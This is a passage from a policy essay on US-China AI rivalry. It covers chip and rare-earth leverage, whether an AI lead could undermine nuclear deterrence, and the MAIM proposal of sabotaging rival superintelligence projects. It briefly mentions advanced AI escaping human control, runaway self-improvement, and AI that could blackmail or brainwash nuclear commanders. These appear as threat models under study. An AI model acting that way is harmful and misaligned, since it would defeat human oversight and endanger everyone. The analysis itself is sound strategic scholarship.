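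So far, record dependence on Taiwan's chips has not produced a firmer American commitment. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) reports that President Trump called arms sales to the island "a very good negotiating chip", and that in September a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion. Harding argues for supporting Taiwan partly because of its position in the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan to the Philippines that limits the Chinese navy's access to the Pacific. New factories in Arizona would not change Taiwan's position, so they may weaken American support less than many Taiwanese fear.

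The years before those factories are ready may be the most dangerous. If Chinese leaders believed that chips could decide the AI race and that the United States would soon be able to make its own, they would have a reason to act early.

### China's hold on minerals

Rare earths are 17 metals with useful magnetic, optical and chemical properties. Most are not especially rare, but separating them from ore and from one another is difficult and polluting. China mines most of the world's supply and refines about 90 per cent of it.

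In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Small amounts of these two metals help magnets keep working when they get hot, so manufacturers use them in magnets for missiles and electric cars. In October China announced controls on five more rare earths, related machinery, some battery materials and industrial diamonds. For the first time it also claimed authority over foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares this claim with America's rules on foreign-made chips.

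Chipmakers need only small quantities of these minerals, but would struggle without them. Yttrium compounds protect the inside of etching machines from corrosive plasma, and many of the motors that move wafers precisely contain rare-earth magnets. Manufacturers use indium in the lasers that connect AI servers. Two other metals that China has restricted, gallium and germanium, go into military radar and night-vision equipment.

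The materials are cheap compared with the damage a shortage could do. China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare earths and magnets in 2024, according to Fishman. He cites an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30 per cent of its supply of a single metal, neodymium, would cost the United States 2.2 per cent of its GDP, or more than $600 billion, which is over 170 times China's export earnings. The estimate comes from a model, and the comparison leaves out what China would lose from American retaliation and lost customers. Still, China's total loss would have to be far larger than its lost sales to match the American one.

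Licence applications also show Beijing which foreign companies use which materials, and Sinica Podcast's *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching* describes the licensing system as a form of surveillance that lets China adjust the pressure. China has thus acquired both powers that Farrell and Newman described, along with the bureaucracy to use them.

### The truce and its extensions

In November 2025, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States suspended its rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies, and both sides eased other trade measures. China kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April.

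Shortages continued after the truce. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's May visit to Beijing says that China agreed to address American concerns about supplies of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about restrictions on equipment for processing rare earths. This promise suggests that the truce had not restored normal trade.

On 9 November 2026, a day before its suspension of new rare earth controls ran out, China extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it also extended, until 27 January 2027, its suspension of restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Short extensions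 let Beijing renew the threat every few weeks while the two sides negotiate a longer deal.

### Did minerals change American chip policy?

The affiliates rule is the clearest case, because Washington suspended it in the same truce that suspended Beijing's October controls. Washington also lifted its restrictions on sales of chip-design software in July 2025, three months after China's rare-earth licences began. The timing suggests that the licences contributed to this decision too. In June, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths and put the United States in a "crunch", according to Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*.

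The link between pressure over minerals and sales of Nvidia's chips is weaker. The Trump administration had other reasons to allow the sales, including Nvidia's lobbying, tariff revenue and the wish to spread American technology. Fishman notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick talked of getting China "addicted" to American chips. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales also came two months after the truce, so Washington did not need it to get China's October controls suspended. The administration may have wanted to keep relations calm, but it could easily have approved the H200 without any pressure over minerals.

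China's leverage did not stop the new American rule on renting chips abroad, which took effect on November 19, 2026, the same week Trump and Xi met again. Five days later, China still extended its suspension of export restrictions on gallium and the other metals. Beijing may have decided that the rule was not worth retaliating over, or it may be waiting until January to respond.

China's minerals have therefore probably given it enough leverage to make Washington reverse some measures, but not to control American chip policy. The threat to withhold minerals seems to work best against a specific rule that Washington can drop without giving up much.

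### When does dependence deter?

A state will accept dependence as long as it thinks a cutoff is unlikely. Suppose building its own secure supply would cost 30 and a sudden cutoff would cost 200. Building is then worthwhile only if the state thinks the chance of a cutoff is above 15 per cent. At 10 per cent, its expected loss is 20, less than the cost of building. If the other side's threats raise the chance to 25 per cent, the expected loss is 50, and the state should build.

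Both countries seem to have passed that point for their most important imports. China is paying for worse chips to escape American control. In February 2026 Vice President JD Vance gathered ministers from more than 50 countries to discuss how to break China's hold on critical minerals. BMW and Renault already sell electric cars without rare earths in their motors, according to The Economist's *Xi Jinping's weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire*.

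Dependence deters best when the threatened state still has something to lose and expects to keep it by doing what its rival wants. Fishman argues that if Washington wants to deter an invasion of Taiwan by threatening to cut off technology, it should let China become more dependent and save the threat for a crisis. If it wants to weaken China before a war, it should cut supplies now. The United States has moved back and forth between these policies, which has given China plenty of warning without keeping it dependent.

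Both sides' leverage is also temporary. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested the United States could break China's hold on rare earths within two years, although Fishman notes that a typical mining project takes nine years to start producing. China may not be able to make advanced chips in volume without foreign machines until after 2030. A government that expects to lose its leverage soon has less reason to save it for a crisis.

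## Could a lead in AI overturn nuclear deterrence?

A nuclear-armed state that falls behind in AI can still threaten to destroy the leading state's cities. The leading state would have to remove that threat to impose its will on its rival and so gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes such an advantage from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could cripple a rival's power grid or defeat its army but would still have to fear its missiles.

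The argument that AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage has four steps:

1. AI takes over much of AI research and speeds it up.
2. The leader's small advantage in AI grows into a large one.
3. The leader uses its better AI to build better weapons.
4. Those weapons disarm a nuclear rival before it can retaliate.

The conclusion depends on all four steps happening. If each has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 6 per cent.

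### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The next month, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

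Both statements could be true. If research problems are getting harder, AI may be doing much of the work just to keep progress steady. But Kavukcuoglu also has a commercial reason to be optimistic. DeepMind's strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, has described the industry's trillion-dollar spending as a bet on self-improving AI and admitted that current revenue cannot justify it, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. The October report is better evidence because it gave measurements, though it cannot rule out a change since then.

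Forecasts also differ. Earlier in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. But Erdil also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of self-improvement, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. A government would normally prepare for a danger with a one-in-five chance of arriving within about two years.

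Mathematics may be a poor guide to AI research, because a computer can check a proof quickly while an experiment on a large model can take weeks. i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI*, a summary of a DeepMind study, notes that even fully automated researchers would have to wait for results. If experiments take 20 per cent of a project's time and AI does everything else instantly, the project finishes only five times as fast. Senior staff at the leading Western companies say, in a statement reproduced by Jack Clark of Anthropic, that they could be close to automating AI research but that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

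### When does a small lead become a large one?

The leader pulls away if each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. Suppose AI takes 12 months to double in capability, and each further doubling takes 30 per cent less time than the last. The doublings then take 12, 8.4, 5.9 months and so on, and the total time approaches

12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

Mathematically, AI capability becomes infinite after 40 months, but a shortage of chips, electricity or good ideas would slow progress before then. If each doubling instead took 20 per cent longer than the last, capability would double fewer than three times in those 40 months.

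The table shows how many times as capable the leader would be as a rival that follows the same path six months behind.

| Months since the leader started | Doublings speed up | Doublings slow down |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 36 | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| 39 | 44 | 1.3 |

Even if progress is speeding up, the leader is less than twice as capable after two years. Most of the gap opens in the last few months, so a rival that waited for clear evidence might have little time to respond.

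The calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. In practice, American and Chinese models have stayed a few months apart despite a large difference in compute, partly because methods leak. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any AI advantage short-lived.

### From better AI to better weapons

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a lead in AI would quickly produce a lead in weapons. In his essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that factories still have to build even a brilliantly designed weapon, and an armed force then has to learn to use it. Both steps involve thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests, which better AI may not speed up much.

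In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. He bases this partly on the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 per cent. AI could do most of this work.

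But the rest of the spending, 31 to 51 per cent, is for producing and launching rockets. If AI cut research and administration costs to nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To make rockets ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale thinks production costs can also fall a long way. A satellite's star tracker, for example, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But a tenfold saving is an optimistic estimate, at least without much better robots.

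### Finding submarines

To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of its weapons within minutes. Submarines are the hardest to find because seawater blocks most light and radio waves. Pimpale proposes three tools: radar satellites that look for the faint wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface, laser satellites that can detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface, and underwater drones that then follow it.

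Radar detects submarine wakes only in certain conditions, and lasers need clear weather. Sightings also go out of date quickly. Six hours after a satellite spots a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour, the submarine could be anywhere in an area of about 11,000 square kilometres. The attacker therefore needs drones to keep track of it, but Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that they could. A drone small enough to go unnoticed has little room for batteries, and it cannot easily report its position from deep water. Better AI would not remove either problem, though it might help engineers design better batteries.

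The defender also has cheaper options than building more submarines. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests sending out underwater drones that imitate a submarine's signature, so that the attacker follows the wrong target. Fearon relays a stranger idea that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, out of reach of anti-submarine forces.

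### Tracking mobile missiles

China and Russia also put missiles on vehicles that can leave their bases in a crisis. Radar satellites can detect these launchers at night and through cloud, and AI can search the images far faster than people can. The Institute for Law & AI describes a more extreme proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which superintelligent AI would use sensors to find a rival's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. The institute is unsure whether this would work.

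Horowitz notes that an attacker that has found a launcher must still send its location to a weapon, which then has to get there. In the 30 minutes an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could reach any point in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres, if the roads allow. Pimpale points out that a submarine-launched missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, which would shrink that area to about 140 square kilometres. An attacker that could steer the missile in flight would have an even smaller area to search, but would have to track every launcher continuously.

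Decoys make this much harder. If a state builds nine convincing decoys for every launcher, the attacker has to hit ten targets instead of one. Both armies in Ukraine already use decoys that copy the heat and radar signatures of real equipment. AI would help an attacker spot decoys and a defender make better ones, so it is unclear which side would gain. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer if the defender is trying to deceive it.

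### Stopping missiles in flight

An attacker with a good missile defence would not have to destroy every weapon on the ground. The United States is working on space-based interceptors under its Golden Dome programme, and Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of them. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so only a small share of the interceptors would be close enough to act when a missile took off. The attacker would have to pay for many more interceptors than it could use at once.

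Defence has also been more expensive than attack. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. He says AI could reverse this if it cut the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000, but he predicts a tenfold cut, which would only make interceptors as expensive as missiles. The rival would probably have good AI too, and could use it to make its missiles cheaper.

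It could also avoid the defence. Fearon mentions missiles that change course unpredictably, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead. A desperate state might smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance. He compares this to drug smuggling, which governments have never managed to stop, and notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

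### Attacking the command system

A cyberattack might stop a rival's leaders from ordering retaliation. The usual countermeasure is to keep nuclear systems off outside networks. Fearon would add strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He also points out that a cyberattack on communications would probably disrupt them only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. Pimpale agrees that hacking the launch system directly is unlikely, but thinks AI could find flaws that let an attacker confuse or delay a rival's early warning.

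States can also arrange for retaliation without orders from the capital. By most accounts, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system would have given local commanders authority to launch if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff. Such a system would reduce what an attacker gains by cutting off a state's leadership, but it would also make an accident more dangerous.

Fearon admits he has no countermeasure against AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons. He adds that if such AI existed, nuclear deterrence might not be among the five worst problems.

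### Why 95 per cent is not enough

Suppose a state has 100 warheads and an attacker destroys each one with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. On average, five survive. The chance that none survives is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 per cent. For an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.3 per cent against each warhead.

Missile defence changes the result considerably. If it stopped nine-tenths of the surviving warheads, each of the original 100 would have a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through. The chance that none did would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent, which still leaves a 39 per cent chance of losing at least one city.

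The result also depends on how the warheads are spread out. If five submarines carried 20 warheads each, and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of sinking each submarine, it would have a 77 per cent chance of destroying all 100 warheads. If it failed, at least 20 would survive. A state that fears a disarming strike can therefore make itself much safer by spreading its warheads over more submarines, launchers and aircraft.

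Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have written about AI and deterrence for Foreign Affairs, told Rodriguez that even a first strike that was 95 per cent effective would not change the stakes. The attacker also would not know its success rate in advance. As Fearon stresses, nobody can rehearse such an attack in full, and AI could only estimate its chances of success from simulations that rely on many assumptions.

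### Fearon's case that deterrence survives

Fearon's larger argument is that a nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield, whereas before 1945 a country had to defeat the enemy's army first. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear rival. The country would have to disarm the rival or build a nearly perfect defence, and he expects countermeasures to defeat both, even if the weaker side had no advanced AI.

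A stronger state could still gain a lot without disarming its rival. Fearon accepts that AI could help such a state take territory that its rival would not risk a nuclear war to keep. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. Better conventional weapons would matter most where both sides care about the same amount, or where the defender cares little. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy likewise said that nuclear deterrence does not rule out coercion.

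Fearon's case is weakest on timing. Decoys, extra submarines and new kinds of missile can take years to build. If AI let the leader find submarines within months, the rival might be vulnerable until it caught up. Winter-Levy and Lalwani see the same danger in a very fast takeoff. But the leader would also need time to build its satellites, drones and interceptors, and rivals would see most of the satellites being launched. Deterrence therefore looks safe against the AI of 2026 and likely to survive gradual progress. An intelligence explosion would make any forecast much less certain, and Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison between people forecasting its effects and gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

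### A mistaken fear can still be dangerous

A state can act on the fear of losing its deterrent even if that loss never happens. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. Patell and Guest note in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that a decisive strategic advantage may be technically impossible, but other countries could still feel threatened enough to consider preventive attack.

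Less drastic reactions are more likely. Pimpale expects states that lose confidence in their deterrents to build more weapons and shorten the time their leaders have to decide. Some of this could happen long before anyone finished the satellites and interceptors that caused the worry. According to Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the United States, China and Russia are already upgrading their arsenals to fill what they see as gaps in deterrence. They have reasons for this apart from AI, so it is hard to tell how much AI has contributed.

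In a crisis, each side's fear that the other may strike first gives it a stronger reason to strike first itself. Each also knows that the other is thinking the same way, which adds to the fear. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely but takes this danger seriously. He proposes making retaliatory forces harder to destroy, so that neither side gains by striking first.

### Would faster progress be safer?

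Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states can only guess at each other's capabilities. She attributes the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962 partly to this kind of uncertainty. Faster progress would shorten the period. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or a troop movement might look to the other side, and might avoid some of the misreadings that turn crises into wars.

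Kreps assumes that governments and rival companies can see roughly how capable each other's AI is, for example from test results and the size of data centres. She admits that secrecy could be an advantage, because a state that is open about its progress could lose out to a more secretive one. Fast progress could also make each side's information outdated sooner. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same collection, thinks speed is itself dangerous because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security.

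Clearer information would calm states only if it was reassuring. Both sides could relax if they learned that their submarines were safe, but a state that learned its submarines would be visible in two years would have a reason to act now. The Modern War Institute points out that uncertainty can even discourage an attack, since a state that cannot tell real launchers from decoys will hesitate to strike. Exact knowledge of where each other's weapons are would therefore be dangerous, though Kreps is probably right that states would be safer if they understood each other's intentions better.

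### Launch on warning and automated retaliation

A state that doubts its weapons would survive an attack may adopt launch on warning, which means firing them when sensors indicate incoming missiles, before any have landed. This makes a disarming strike harder, but it can leave leaders only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely signaled an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be a malfunction and reported it to his superiors as one.

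Leaders who fear an attack are more likely to believe a false alarm. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If leaders think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that day, an alarm will seem only 9 per cent likely to be real. If worries about a rival's AI have raised their estimate to 1 in 100, the same alarm from the same sensors will seem 91 per cent likely to be real.

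AI could help here by recognising a launch sooner, which would give leaders more time to think. But Horowitz notes that there are almost no real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train such a system on simulated ones. An enemy might also fool the system, and officers who trusted it too much might not question a false alarm the way Petrov did.

A state could go further and automate the decision to retaliate. In 2022 North Korea said it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, and some American analysts want an AI-enabled equivalent. Automation appeals partly because it could make a threat more believable, since an attacker could not hope that the other side's leaders would lose their nerve. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of how AI models behave in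 simulated nuclear crises, cites experiments suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible.

Armed forces also have good reasons to keep people in control, since they want weapons that work and that fire only when ordered to. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, but such promises often leave open whether AI may assess the warnings those humans rely on.

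Horowitz expects confidence in a second strike to matter most, because a state that is surer it could retaliate has less reason to automate dangerously. A sudden scare about AI is therefore especially risky, since new submarines take years to build, while a government that already has early-warning sensors can switch to launch on warning almost at once.

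## Can the threat of sabotage stop a rival from building superintelligence?

A state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent to a rival's AI could try to stop the rival from building that AI. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this idea the core of *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025, six weeks after Wang told President Trump that America must win the AI war. They argued that great powers would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and that each would refrain from making such a bid because it expected the others to sabotage it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

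### The proposal

Suppose a government learns that a rival is close to superintelligence. The rival may be able to dominate every other state if it keeps control of the AI, and if it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone, including the rival's allies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that the government would disrupt the project rather than wait to find out which happens. Promises would not help much. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

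The main goal of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* is to prevent an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. This might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

They also think frontier projects are easy to disrupt. Training needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. Security at most companies is lax, and only a few factories make the chips. A developer that tried to protect itself against every threat would spend time and money on security while its competitors could put theirs into research.

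A hostile state could take increasingly dangerous steps to stop the project. It could start by spying on it, then move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training, open cyberattacks, and finally physical strikes on data centres. Each step would also be a warning that worse could follow.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest several ways to make the threat of sabotage less dangerous. Governments would tell one another which projects they could not accept and how they might respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would also learn to distinguish a bid for dominance from a site that only runs consumer services, and avoid hardening their AI projects so heavily that rivals saw it as a drastic escalation. In time, inspections could replace some spying.

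In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy separates the proposal's forecast that states will sabotage threatening AI projects from its advice to preserve this mutual vulnerability as the safest realistic way to develop superintelligence. The forecast could be right even if the advice is wrong.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

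MAIM takes its name from nuclear strategy but works differently. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and argue that MAIM lacks or might lack them.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | No clear point at which AI progress becomes intolerable |
| Warning | Sensors can detect incoming missiles | Rivals may miss a hidden project or misjudge a visible one |
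| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could help an attacker disguise itself |
| Ability to respond after an attack | Very likely to survive | Unclear |
| Effect of the response | Near-certain devastation | Sabotage may fail, and the target can rebuild |
| Control of the weapon | A warhead stays inert until someone fires it | An advanced AI might escape control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the consequences | Few governments have accepted the idea |

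Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this comparison holds MAIM to the wrong standard. MAD is deterrence by punishment, in which a nuclear power waits for an attack and then retaliates. MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial. A state acts before its rival's project succeeds, so it does not need forces that can survive a first strike. They compare this approach to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

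MAIM's proponents also say that it does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a developer whoever the saboteur might be. This is less convincing, because a warning works best if the recipient knows who sent it and why. If a training run fails and the developer cannot tell sabotage from a fault in its own software, it may try again or blame a country that did nothing.

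MAIM also has a more modest goal than MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement with better verification. It could therefore be useful without lasting as long as nuclear deterrence has. But it may require actual sabotage, while MAD fails if either side attacks.

### When would an attack pay?

Imagine that China's leaders are considering an attack on an American AI project. The attack is worthwhile if

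p × L > C

where L is the loss they expect if the project continues, p is the chance that the attack prevents this loss, and C is the expected cost of retaliation.

Suppose they put the harm of American dominance at 100 and the harm of a major war at 200. If they think the project has a 30 per cent chance of leading to American dominance, L is 30. If a missile strike has a 10 per cent chance of starting a major war, C is 20. The table varies these invented figures and adds a covert cyberattack, which has only a 2 per cent chance of starting a war.

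| Situation | L | p | p × L | C | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strike, doubtful leaders | 30 | 50% | 15 | 20 | No |
| Missile strike, alarmed leaders | 60 | 50% | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| Missile strike, alarmed leaders, project spread over many sites | 60 | 25% | 15 | 20 | No |
| Missile strike, alarmed leaders, war twice as likely | 60 | 50% | 30 | 40 | No |
| Covert cyberattack, doubtful leaders | 30 | 20% | 6 | 4 | Yes |

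A missile strike becomes worthwhile if the leaders' estimate of the danger doubles. It stops being worthwhile if the United States halves the strike's chance of success or makes war twice as likely. The cyberattack would probably fail, but even doubtful leaders might try it because the risk is so low. Covert sabotage is therefore much easier to imagine than a missile strike. But nobody knows the real values, and a fairly small error in estimating any of them could reverse the decision.

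Deterrence depends on a different calculation, made by the state that is building the AI. Suppose success is worth 100 to that state, the project costs 10, and sabotage would stop it 80 per cent of the time. Going ahead is still worth

0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10

so the state goes ahead. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a similar objection. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, which is about all it would lose if it ignored the threat and suffered the sabotage. David Abecassis, another critic, also argued that sabotage would not be costly enough to deter a determined state.

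The threat is stronger if sabotage destroys something the state could otherwise have kept. If it also wrecked data centres worth 15 to the rest of the economy, going ahead would be worth 10 − 0.8 × 15 = −2, and the state would be better off stopping. But a government is harder to deter if it expects to gain more from superintelligence. If success were worth 200 instead of 100, going ahead would be worth 18 even with the extra damage.

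Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to go ahead. The rival would have to spend money on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose less risky methods than a recursion. If it also refused to negotiate or accept inspections, other states would have good evidence of its intentions. All of this could buy time, but that would achieve much less than deterring the rival from trying.

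### Seeing the threat in time

A state has to recognise a dangerous project before it can sabotage it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes two ways to get this wrong. American analysts might see China buying large numbers of chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and recommend sabotage. Or they might miss a new method that let China reach superintelligence with little warning.

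Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch. Epoch AI, for example, used satellite images to roughly estimate the computing power at Horinger. But satellite images don't reveal better algorithms or more efficient ways to use data. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. Arnold notes that its developers credited much of their success to better algorithms.

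Monitoring many developers also creates more opportunities for error. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models. Suppose Chinese analysts assess each of 12 harmless projects once a year, and mistake a harmless project for a bid for dominance 2 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22 per cent in one year

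1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70 per cent in five years

A sensible government would double-check before acting, but it would have less time to do so if it thought AI could suddenly start improving much faster. Both sides would know this, and Arnold worries that each might then strike first because it expected the other to.

Spying can add to the danger, because the access that reveals a project's progress may also let a spy steal the model. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that theft could count as mild sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft is less provocative than a missile strike, but if the main danger is that people will lose control of the AI, a second copy in another country makes things worse.

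Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information is dangerous, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They propose talks and inspections to improve the information states have. Their reply is persuasive if states would attack threatening AI projects even without a doctrine of sabotage. But if states would otherwise have tolerated their rivals' projects, the doctrine turns a misjudgement that might have been harmless into a reason to attack.

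### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a huge number of AI systems designing their own successors, without human help, would clearly justify disruption. But a company could approach this point gradually. People at Google DeepMind, for example, were still involved in about 88 per cent of code changes in October 2026. If that share fell to 60 per cent, then 30, then 10, it would be hard to say when a rival government should act. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because no single step seems serious enough to justify a war.

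Abecassis raised the opposite worry, that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years. Suppose a rival needs two months to detect a recursion, one to confirm it and another to prepare an attack. The rival would have eight months to spare if the recursion took a year, but would attack too late if it took three months. Governments could set an earlier red line to be safe, but it would catch more harmless research.

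Red lines don't have to be exact to deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Delaney points out that nobody has said exactly what would get a Russian aircraft shot down in NATO airspace, but he thinks Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that incursions would go unpunished. Early, limited sabotage could also show a rival where the line is.

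These examples involve deliberate acts by armed forces. A government does not shut down another country's power grid by accident, but an AI company might cross a foreign government's red line without its own government noticing, by automating its research a little further each month to save money. A vague threat can discourage flagrant behaviour, but is less useful against a gradual change that thousands of engineers make for commercial reasons.

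### Stopping a project or delaying it

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state for long. Such a state could rebuild a damaged data centre, move the work elsewhere, spread training over many sites or put the chips in a hardened bunker. Rebuilding would be slow in 2026 because advanced chips are in short supply. But the knowledge would survive, and a backup of a one-trillion-weight model fits on a single hard drive.

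Earlier attacks on nuclear programmes had mixed results. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly finished Iraqi reactor. Iraq then pursued a larger and more secret programme, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret, and Syria did not retaliate or rebuild it.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, came closer to the kind of covert attack that MAIM envisages. In 2009 and 2010, it probably wrecked about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. It did not start a war, but Iran replaced the machines and soon had more than before. In a 1993 study published by the US Air Force's Air University, Prebeck concluded that the United States should not depend on preventive attacks to stop nuclear proliferation, partly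 because no single attack was certain to remove every weapon.

A delay might still be enough. If the leader is six months ahead and an attack sets it back by nine, the attacker is now three months ahead. The victim then has a strong reason to sabotage the attacker's project in return. Delaney thinks China would have to offer to limit its own AI if it wanted the United States to accept a delay. Otherwise Washington would probably see the sabotage as an attempt to win the race.

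Mutual sabotage could slow both countries down, but they might achieve the same slowdown by agreement and lose far less. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the competition as a series of games and suggests that risks that build up over time, such as misuse or misaligned AI, could lead the two sides to cooperate on keeping dangerous AI from spreading.

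### The danger of escalation

The three RAND critics thought the threat of a large physical attack was not credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats their point that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Destroying only a handful would leave the rest working. China would also have to strike from a great distance, and its known intercontinental missiles carry nuclear warheads, so American officers who saw one approaching would have to assume the attack was nuclear.

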